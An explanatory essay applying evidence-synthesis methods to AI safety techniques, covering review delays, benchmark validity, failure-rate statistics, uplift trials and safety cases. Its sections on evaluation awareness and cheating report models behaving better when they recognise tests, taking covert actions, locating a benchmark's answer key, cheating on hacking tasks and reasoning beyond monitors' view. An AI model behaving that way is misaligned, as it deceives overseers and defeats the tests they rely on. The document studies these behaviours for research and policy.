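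Sometimes results show no steady trend across models. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to use training data that teach a model something useful and something harmful at once. They first trained a model on invented documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special mode, marked by a made-up word. Next they trained it on examples of dangerous advice while telling it that it was in that mode. Finally, they tested it without the made-up word, hoping the bad behaviour would not appear.

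This worked fairly well in a model with 120 billion parameters. The rate of dangerous advice was 21%, compared with 49% for a model trained without the invented documents, and the rate of other misbehaviour was 17% instead of 41%. The same recipe did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family. In a 550-billion-parameter model, it reduced the other misbehaviour but made no notable difference to the dangerous advice.

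Size may not be why the technique failed on the 30-billion model. O'Brien and colleagues had adjusted the recipe to suit the 120-billion model, and even there the result depended on the settings. When they used six times as many invented documents, the rate of dangerous advice rose from 26% to 38%. Adjusting the recipe for the 30-billion model might make it work. A reviewer reading only the published results can't tell whether the technique fails at that size or just needs different settings.

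A technique can also pass tests in several models and still have a weakness that every test missed. In inoculation prompting, a simpler relative of this method, the developer instructs the model to behave badly during the harmful part of its training, then removes the instruction. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reproduced the benefit in two more models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-2.5-32B. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which the benefit depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. With no instructions, treated models gave bad answers 2% of the time and untreated models 11%. With some instructions, the treated models' rate rose to 13%. Repeating the original test in more models would not have revealed this dependence on instructions.

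Tests of one technique on successive generations of a commercial model are harder to find, since outsiders can rarely add or remove a developer's safeguards, so researchers have compared the finished products instead. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, including by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT.

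A pattern within one generation can also reverse in the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) scored Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In generation 2.5, the large Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash (1.94 against 1.71). In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic than Flash (1.46 against 1.53). A developer therefore shouldn't assume a new model is as safe as the old one, though these before-after comparisons can't show which technique helped or failed.

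### What could a reviewer combine?

Suppose a reviewer finds ten tests of a technique, all on models from one family. The models share much of their design and training data, so their results will tend to agree whether or not the technique works elsewhere. A standard formula gives the number of independent results that *n* related ones are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between them. With ten results and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is about 1.8. An ecologist who sampled ten ponds on one farm would have the same difficulty.

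Company names don't reliably show which models are related. Three of the five models in the SafeRemind test (DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ and AM-Thinking-v1) were built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. One name can also cover several models. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticises a review of AI in mental health care for ignoring this. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-4, and accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. A reviewer who pools every study of "GPT-4" may be averaging results from different interventions.

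It would be safer to average the results within each family first and then compare families. Suppose a technique reduces harmful answers by 24, 20, 18, 16 and 12 percentage points in five unrelated families. The mean is 18 and the standard deviation, *s*, is about 4.5. With *k* families and a multiplier *t* of 2.78 for such a small sample, the 95% ranges are

- for the average effect: 18 ± t × s / √k, or about 12 to 24 points
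- for the effect in one new family: 18 ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k), or about 4 to 32 points.

The official needs the second range, because the rule will apply to particular new models. Published meta-analyses often emphasise the first, which can make a result look more dependable than it is.

Even the wider range assumes that the next family will resemble the first five about as closely as those five resemble one another. That assumption could fail if a new training method changed how the technique works. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would be of little use if developers trained models to do most of their reasoning without writing it down.

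The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues may show such a change. In the 120-billion model, documents about unsafe behaviour worked better than documents about harmless quirks, such as an AI that relates every question to baking. In the 550-billion model, the two kinds worked about equally well. The technique may therefore have worked for partly different reasons in the two models, which would make an average of their results hard to interpret.

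Broad findings may carry over to another model even when results on individual tasks do not. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied what happens when the automatic tests used to reward a model in training sometimes pass wrong answers. Before collecting any replication data, the team registered three criteria for judging whether their main findings held in a second model family. This prevented them from choosing afterwards which findings counted as a successful replication. All three criteria were met. But none of 128 individual tasks favoured training with the faulty tests in all three families they compared. The average effect was close to zero, so the disagreement between tasks may be mostly noise.

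*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) proposes judging the age of each claim instead of each paper. A score or a ranking may be wrong after one new model release, while an explanation of why models make a certain error may last longer. Findings about people, such as whether doctors trust a model's advice, may last longer still. Nobody has tested these categories, but they suggest a sensible rule for an entry on a safety technique. Reviewers should report the size of the effect with the name and date of the newest model tested, and separately record any evidence about how the technique works.

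### A review that is out of date when it appears

Systematic reviewers work slowly compared with AI developers. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* found that medical reviews were published a median of 8 months after their last search for studies. The median was 20 months for the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews social programmes, according to *Searching and reporting in Campbell Collaboration systematic reviews*. *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews* reports that Campbell teams took a median of 2.4 years from publishing a protocol to publishing the review.

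Anthropic and OpenAI together released 14 leading models in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days, according to the Chinese technology report *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (新智元, 2026). In one week in late September, the two companies released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, according to *Last Week in AI #345* (2026).

The timeline below combines a hypothetical review with real releases. The release dates come from that Chinese report, Iacono, and Willison's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026). The review takes eight months from last search to publication, the median for medical reviews.

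| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| 30 November 2025 | The reviewers run their last search and find a test on both models |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 |
| 31 July 2026 | The review appears |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna |

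When the review appears, it has nothing on either company's newest model, and less than two months later it is another generation behind. The example also understates the usual delay, because it assumes that someone tested the November models and wrote up the results within weeks. In an audit of 40 AI studies, Iacono found that the newest model tested was a median of 56 days old when a preprint appeared and 395 days old when a journal article did. If the newest study in the search were a typical preprint, its model would be about 10 months old when the review came out, or about 21 months old if the study were a typical journal article.

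By then, many users will have switched to newer models. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports that models had a half-life of six weeks in data from Vercel, a hosting company for software developers. Most of the traffic went to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers probably switch faster than a hospital or a ministry would.

A review of old models isn't necessarily wrong. In medicine, an analysis of 100 reviews found that conclusions had a half-life of 5.5 years, and that 7% of the reviews were already out of date on publication day. If conclusions expire at a steady rate, the share that expire during a delay is

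1 − 0.5^(delay / half-life).

A delay of 8 months and a half-life of 66 months give 8%, close to the 7% in the analysis. With the same delay, a half-life of one year would give 37%, and a half-life of six months would give 60%. Nobody has measured the half-life of conclusions about AI safety techniques, and it probably varies a good deal between techniques.

Slow publication is only part of the reason that studies cover old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records on the use of language models in medicine. The average age of the newest model in a study rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. Randomised trials tested especially old models, mainly because 62% of the trials used a model family that its developer had discontinued. The 22 trials of families still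 in development used models about as new as those in other studies. That is a small sample, but it suggests that running a randomised trial doesn't require using an older model.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) likewise found that the models in a typical paper were already behind the best available when researchers tested them. Of the papers available in full, only 18.4% gave the test date. Both analyses mostly concern practical uses of AI. Safety researchers have a better reason to choose older or smaller models, since they often need to alter the model and can't do that with the newest commercial ones.

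### Can living evidence keep up?

One remedy is living evidence, a review or database that its authors update continually as studies appear. It has sometimes worked. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane review whose authors searched for new studies every month and published three full updates in two years.

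Most teams do not keep their living reviews up to date. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* reports that 13 of Cochrane's 25 living reviews on COVID-19 were never updated and another 8 were updated only once, even though the subject had plenty of money and attention. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (2026), a broader survey of 76 living reviews, found a median of two versions per review. Of the reviews with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None carried a notice that updates had stopped, so readers could easily mistake an abandoned review for a current one.

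The workload is hard to plan for. In a pilot study, teams had between 3 and 300 new records to screen each month, and authors spent between 5 minutes and 32 hours. A living review of AI safeguards would probably be towards the upper end. Its organisers would need money for permanent staff. Each entry should give the date of the last search, even if that search found nothing.

A shared database should be easier to maintain than dozens of separate reviews, because one search can find evidence for many questions. Conservation Evidence is building a "Living Evidence Database" alongside its paper-screening software. It plans to have its staff act as "evidence brokers", who would help other organisations quickly produce reviews from the database. It has also begun recombining its evidence to assess actions that users define, and has funding for a prototype chatbot. A similar system for AI safety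 could let the official ask about filtering in large models without waiting for a new review.

### Letting AI do some of the work

Early tests showed that results depend heavily on how people set up the AI. In *Leveraging AI to improve evidence synthesis in conservation*, Berger-Tal, Wong and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to screen 11,270 records for studies of how artificial light affects birds. With only written instructions, it found 66 of the 215 relevant papers. When they also gave it examples of papers to include and exclude, it found 200. Newer models are far more capable, but reviewers still need to check a sample of the rejected papers, because otherwise they won't notice if the model has missed relevant ones.

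Iyer and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could answer questions from the Conservation Evidence database. According to Grimwood and Christie's *AI evidence pipelines could offer reliable support for conservation decisions*, the researchers gave ten models thousands of multiple-choice questions, each with its answer on a particular page. Experts from the Conservation Evidence team answered a smaller selection of the questions for comparison.

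Three of the leading models answered between 95.6% and 97.8% of questions correctly when using the best method of searching the database, which combined keywords with a search by meaning. The experts averaged 94.8%, a difference that could be due to chance, and took over two minutes per question. Without access to the database, the models' average scores fell to between 62.6% and 69.8%. A manager who asks an ordinary chatbot about bat gantries may therefore get a much worse answer than one who uses a system connected to the evidence.

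The test measured whether a model could find a fact on a page, but not whether it could do the harder parts of a reviewer's job, which are weighing five conflicting studies and recognising when none of them apply to a given site. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old. Current models would probably do better, but confirming that requires rerunning the test.

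Four organisations that set standards for reviews have agreed on how reviewers should use such tools: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence and JBI, which specialises in health care. Cochrane's *Setting the standards for responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* summarises their joint position. Reviewers may use AI if they report and justify it, keep people overseeing the work, and make sure it doesn't weaken the review's methods. They remain responsible for the result. The organisations also ask the makers of AI tools to be open about limitations and possible biases.

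AI can also contaminate the evidence. In *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?*, Reynolds and colleagues warn that people using AI to generate fake papers could cause an "existential crisis" for evidence synthesis. A reviewer who unknowingly includes several invented studies may confidently reach a false conclusion. They propose a network of living databases, hosted by different institutions, that could be updated when journals correct or retract papers. Some of them work on the Conservation Evidence database and so have an interest in the proposal, but fake papers are a problem for any reviewer who relies on published text.

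AI safety tests can be easier to repeat than conservation studies. Anyone with enough computing power can rerun a test on a public model if the original team releases its code and data, whereas nobody can rerun a ten-year study of nesting turtles to confirm that it took place. A database of safety techniques could record whether someone outside the original team has repeated each test. This check would not work for results on a company's private models.

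Faster updating also can't make up for tests that nobody has run. Only 3 of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Repeating every test after each release would be wasteful, so Iacono suggests retesting the claims that are most likely to change and would matter most if they did. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can swap in a newer model.

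Retesting a monitor could mean running a fixed set of attacks, along with some new ones, against each new model before release. Retesting refusal training would require a copy of each new model that hasn't had the training. Data filtering is the hardest to test, because a proper comparison means training the model twice. Few developers will do that for their largest models, so even a database updated daily might have to rely on results from small ones.

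## Can a test show that a technique prevents harms that have not happened?

If researchers trained every new model twice, with and without the data filter, the official would have current scores on weapons questions, but the rule is meant to prevent attacks. A warden who fences a seabird colony can count the chicks that survive, but the worst harms that people fear from AI, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with a model's help, have not happened. Researchers therefore have to use surrogate measures and argue that these are related to the harm.

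### When can one measure stand in for another?

Conservationists also use surrogates, such as counts of snares and arrests, but they can eventually compare them with the number of animals. A surrogate is valid for judging an intervention if the intervention's effect on the surrogate reliably predicts its effect on the outcome. A general relationship between the two isn't enough. For example, the earlier meta-analysis of predator control found that hatching improved but the number of breeding birds did not clearly rise, so someone who measured only hatching would have overrated the intervention.

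The argument for data filtering has three steps. The filter has to lower the model's score, the lower score has to mean that the model is less useful to an attacker, and the reduced help has to lead to fewer or less harmful attacks. The two closest tests covered only the first step. Researchers can study the second in trials with people, but for now they can only argue for the third.

Psychologists have long had a similar problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes several ways to check this. A good test covers all the important parts of its subject and uses realistic tasks. Its scores predict later performance, and they correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same thing than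 with scores on tests of different things. Nobody can check whether scores predict a harm that has never occurred, so the other checks matter more for such harms.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and had 29 experts read the papers that remained. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, since people disagree about what counts as "harmless". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

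Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity. This count is generous because it includes authors' suggestions that their design captured users' aims better than earlier ones. The percentages are also approximate, since two reviewers who independently read a sample of 46 papers agreed only moderately. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment. The review is better evidence about how people build benchmarks than about any particular safety test.

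### Do safety scores measure safety?

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks closely followed their general capability scores. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) grouped 56 benchmarks by what each claimed to measure and checked whether those in a group ranked 53 models in a similar order. Benchmarks for capabilities such as reasoning mostly did, but safety benchmarks often did not. Within the groups for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another.

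For example, in one question from a popular bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Better reasoning can therefore raise the score without any change in bias. Desai and colleagues note that accuracy on this benchmark is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new commercial models.

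The scoring method also mattered. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade free-form answers tended to agree with one another, even when they were meant to measure different things. Safety may have many parts that don't rise and fall together, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Still, a reviewer shouldn't combine results from two benchmarks just because both descriptions mention "refusal".

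Tests on matched pairs of models avoid much of the problem with capability. A filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart have nearly the same general ability, so ability cannot explain much of the difference between their scores. A team can check this by also reporting scores on general knowledge, as both of the closest filtering tests did. The problem is much more serious when a developer compares this year's model with last year's.

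Desai and colleagues also found that models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones. This supports reporting both scores together, because a technique that just made a model refuse more often would raise the first score and lower the second.

### How many trials would it take?

Even a perfect surrogate would leave a problem with rare failures. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each independent trial. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

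(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14%, or about 1 in 7 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A monitor that catches all 20 attacks in a test could still miss one attack in seven. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, a team needs about three million trials with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. A one-in-a-million failure would still happen 100 times a day on a service that handled 100 million requests daily.

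The trials also have to be independent. A team might reach three million trials by running 1,000 prompts 3,000 times each, but repeated answers to one prompt tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is 0.5, each set of 3,000 is worth only about two independent trials, according to the formula for related results in the previous section. The team would have the equivalent of 2,000 independent trials, and the bound would be 1 in 670 instead of 1 in a million.

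More trials of the same kind also can't help with situations that the test leaves out. Let *u* be the share of real use that resembles nothing in the test. The safeguard might fail every time in those situations, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate is

(1 − u) × 3/n + u.

With three million clean trials and *u* at 1%, the bound is about 1%, which is 10,000 times what the team hoped for. The bound depends almost entirely on how closely the test resembles real use.

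### What if the model recognises the test?

A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Recognizing that an interaction is a test is called evaluation awareness, though the term doesn't imply consciousness.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a study the company ran with Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception. The study aimed to reduce scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. As a surrogate for scheming, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

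Researchers trained versions of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then compared these versions with the originals in 26 evaluations containing more than 180 simulated situations. Other researchers had built the evaluations separately from the training material, so a model could not pass by repeating what it had practised. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction for each.

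The trained models also recognised tests more often. To find out whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better recognition of tests, which would not help in ordinary use.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and let *a* be the share of tests it recognises. Then

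measured rate = (1 − a) × rate when the model does not suspect a test.

If the trained o3 recognised 90% of the tests, its measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 4% on the tests it did not recognise. But recognition is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 13% to 0.4%, because the share of tests the model failed to recognise would have had to shrink by a factor of about 32, for example from 80% to 2.5%. A smaller change would be enough if the model mainly learned to recognise the tests on which it had misbehaved most often. So the training probably had some real effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

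OpenAI also tried the technique on conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT, where deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. This reduction was much smaller, but OpenAI measured it differently and doesn't fully understand why the results differ. The company also found that ordinary training to improve a model's abilities made it better at recognising tests. Comparing the model with copies given the same amount of ordinary training would have shown how much of the extra recognition came from the training against covert actions.

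*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves that an average score cannot reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. One model might always behave well in tests and never in real use, while another behaves well half the time in both. Averaged over an equal mix of tests and real use, both score 50%. In another of the paper's examples, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below a limit of 10%. If tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

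Bad results are more trustworthy than good ones here, because a model that deceives its testers can clearly deceive people, but one that doesn't may only be showing how it behaves when it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Conservation Evidence's category for that outcome would be "unknown effectiveness".

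Later research is mixed on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a sentence to each prompt saying that it was a test reduced bias in almost every model tried. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of tests made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. But Knecht and colleagues inserted or removed statements of test awareness in the reasoning of several openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers.

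These results may not conflict, because the models and behaviours differed. A model may also still recognise a test after its statements about being tested are removed. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to follow a particular coding habit more often in tests than in ordinary use. In one model they suppressed every detected mention of being tested, but a difference of 7 percentage points remained. In a smaller model, the remaining difference was 65 points.

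Developers usually measure how often a model recognises tests by searching its written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but this method is becoming less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at unprompted mentions would have thought that recognition was becoming rarer.

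Donnelly and colleagues then tried to detect from a model's internal activity whether it had recognised a test. They trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They could then check other detection methods against the symbol. None of the three families of methods they tried was reliable, even though there were fairly obvious signs that the tests were tests.

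The OpenAI study depended on reading the models' reasoning, which may not remain possible. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee models are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

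Models can also exploit a test to get a better score. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI found cheating by all five leading models it tested on hacking tasks. AISI treats its figures as minimums because its monitor may have missed some cases. Cheating in these tests can make a model look more capable than it is, so scores can be too high as well as too low.

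Reviewers can at least ask whether a team ran each task in two versions, one that looked like a test and one that looked like ordinary use. A large difference in the model's behaviour between the two would be a warning, but a small difference would be only mildly reassuring, because the model might have detected that both were tests.

### What if people adapt to the safeguard?

People who misuse AI adapt more deliberately than models do. A safeguard may block every attack in a test and fail a month later because someone has found a new attack. Similarly, poachers may learn where rangers patrol and set their snares elsewhere. If patrols then find fewer snares, poaching may have declined, or the snares may be better hidden.

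One way to allow for this is to measure how much effort an attack takes. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's experts needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. Like other before-after comparisons, this one doesn't show which safeguard helped. Hours of expert work are also a surrogate for the difficulty of real misuse, since misusers may be less skilled than AISI's team but have months to try.

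The comparison with poachers has limits. A poacher has to visit the reserve, can set only so many snares, and risks arrest each time. Somebody attacking an AI model can make thousands of attempts from home and post a successful method online, so later attackers don't have to find their own. If the model can be downloaded, attackers can practise without the developer knowing. But a developer that runs its own service can record every attempt and fix a weakness for all users at once, which no ranger can do across a reserve.

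In both cases, protection in one place may shift the harm to another. If rangers drive poachers into the next valley, a count in their own valley will overstate how many animals they saved. Likewise, a filter on one company's model may send an attacker to a competitor's, and a test of the first model alone would make it look as if the filter had prevented an attack that still took place. The official's rule would do more good if it covered every model an attacker could easily switch to.

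### Trials of what people can do with AI

Randomised trials can get closer to the outcome by measuring what people achieve with a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials, often called "uplift" studies, in which researchers randomly decide who gets access to AI and compare the groups' performance. To study biological weapons, researchers would use a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills.

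A trial that compares people with and without access to a model measures the danger of the model, not the benefit of a safeguard. To test data filtering, researchers would need at least one group with a model trained on filtered data and another with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. A third group with only a search engine would show how much of the model's help the filter had removed.

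Such trials need many participants. Suppose 20% of beginners complete the task with the unfiltered model and 10% with the filtered one. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new causal claims, which would raise the number to about 330 per group. Researchers can run hundreds of benchmark questions on a model in minutes, but this trial would take hundreds of people and perhaps weeks of laboratory time.

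Participants without access can also distort the randomised comparison by secretly using a chatbot. If a quarter of them do so and benefit as much as those given access, the measured effect will be about a quarter too small, making the model look safer than it is. The developer may also update the model halfway through, so researchers should fix the version in advance. Even a well-run trial measures what volunteers do in a limited time on a safe substitute task, and determined criminals might do better or worse.

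These trials suit a meta-analysis better than the other possible substitutes for outcome data, because each one estimates a difference between randomised groups. But the trials would have to measure similar things, and researchers don't yet agree on what "uplift" means. The research organisation RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while AISI has used it for studies of harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses it and has applied it to differences between versions of a model. A reviewer could pool several trials of beginners attempting the same laboratory task, but shouldn't combine them with trials of programmers or students.

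### What can incident records add?

Records of AI failures are the closest equivalent to counting dead birds. Some databases also include events that haven't caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s monitor separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) classifies the study of covert actions as a hazard because nobody had suffered harm. A reviewer should count the two separately, since a rise in hazards could simply mean that researchers are running more tests.

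Incidents can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI says it paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the hacking exercise that affected real people. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. AISI describes the incident as one of several across the sector.

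These incident records are much less useful for deciding which safeguards work. They rarely include the number of times a system ran without trouble, so a reviewer can't calculate a failure rate. As with ivory seizures, reports may rise because harm is increasing or because people are recording more of it. A reviewer could combine counts from several companies if they all defined incidents the same way and reported how much people used their models. Without those figures, the records are more useful as a list of ways safeguards fail.

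Data on minor incidents could help to check surrogate measures such as safety benchmarks. If models with better scores on a benchmark had fewer minor incidents per million uses, the benchmark would be more credible. It might still be a poor predictor of catastrophes, which could have different causes.

A record with no catastrophes is weak evidence that a technique prevents them. By the same arithmetic as before, three years without a catastrophe is compatible with an annual probability as high as 63%. That figure assumes a constant risk, but the risk may change as models become more capable.

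### Can an argument stand in for outcomes?

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also have to show that disasters are unlikely without waiting for enough of them to measure how often they occur. They often write a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. The evidence can include tests, expert judgement, mathematical proofs and data from real use.

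A developer that wants to offer a filtered model through its own service might claim that the model will not help a beginner to make a dangerous virus. That claim would depend on several others:

- The model lacks the necessary knowledge, according to tests against an unfiltered twin.
- Users cannot supply the missing knowledge themselves.
- A monitor catches people who try to get around the filter.
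- Nobody can steal the model and retrain it.

Setting out the argument this way shows where it is weak. The second claim is doubtful because O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models used information in the prompt about as well as unfiltered ones did. The developer would therefore have to find another safeguard or make a more modest claim.

A safety case can also reduce the number of trials that a developer needs. Suppose each of two monitors catches 3,000 attacks out of 3,000, so that each plausibly misses at most one in 1,000. If their failures are independent, at most one attack in a million gets past both, and the developer needs 6,000 trials to show this instead of three million. But the same trick may work on both monitors. If the second misses even a tenth of the attacks that get past the first, the combined rate could be as high as one in 10,000. The developer therefore has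 to test whether the monitors fail together, by trying attacks designed to beat both.

Safety cases are difficult to make for AI. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers build an aircraft to a precise specification and understand how its parts behave, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. When a company builds a product on someone else's model, that model may also change without notice, and the company's safety case then no longer describes the system in use. Lee and colleagues recommend updating safety cases continually as new test results and monitoring data come in.

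Developers usually write the safety cases for their own systems, and a persuasive case can still be wrong. An outside reviewer needs to examine it, as METR did with Anthropic's argument about misalignment. The reviewer should look especially for failures the developer has not considered, because a safety case may thoroughly address every danger it lists but omit a more important one.

A reviewer cannot average safety cases the way a meta-analysis averages trials, because each case concerns a particular system in a particular setting, and developers may mean different things by "acceptably safe". The reviewer can still combine the evidence for a claim that many cases share, such as that filtering removes dangerous knowledge. Comparing the cases would also show how much they rely on the same studies. If five developers all cite one test on a small research model, the reviewer should count that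 test once.

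## Could demanding evidence delay protection?

Tests take time, and a useful safeguard protects nobody until developers adopt it. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". People who want to bring conservation's methods to AI safety also have to consider that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

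### The case against waiting

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to setting the standard of proof so high that governments neglect hard-to-study risks, not to using evidence.

They argue that the existing evidence is lopsided, partly because companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers could learn little from the incident. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure. They can easily check whether a model makes openly hostile remarks about a group of people, but subtler bias is harder to detect and often persists in models trained not to make such remarks.

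There is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. By the arithmetic in the previous section, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so they were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

Some industries have deliberately exploited uncertainty. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues print these statements beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a Californian AI bill, and invite readers to guess which is which. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who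 helped run the company's campaign and later regretted it, as writing that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The resemblance shows that people can misuse the argument, but not that the argument is wrong about AI. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence. The evidence on AI-assisted epidemics is much thinner. The comparison fits better when a company withholds unfavourable results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which academics advised the state, draws lessons from both tobacco and oil companies, but states that it doesn't mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

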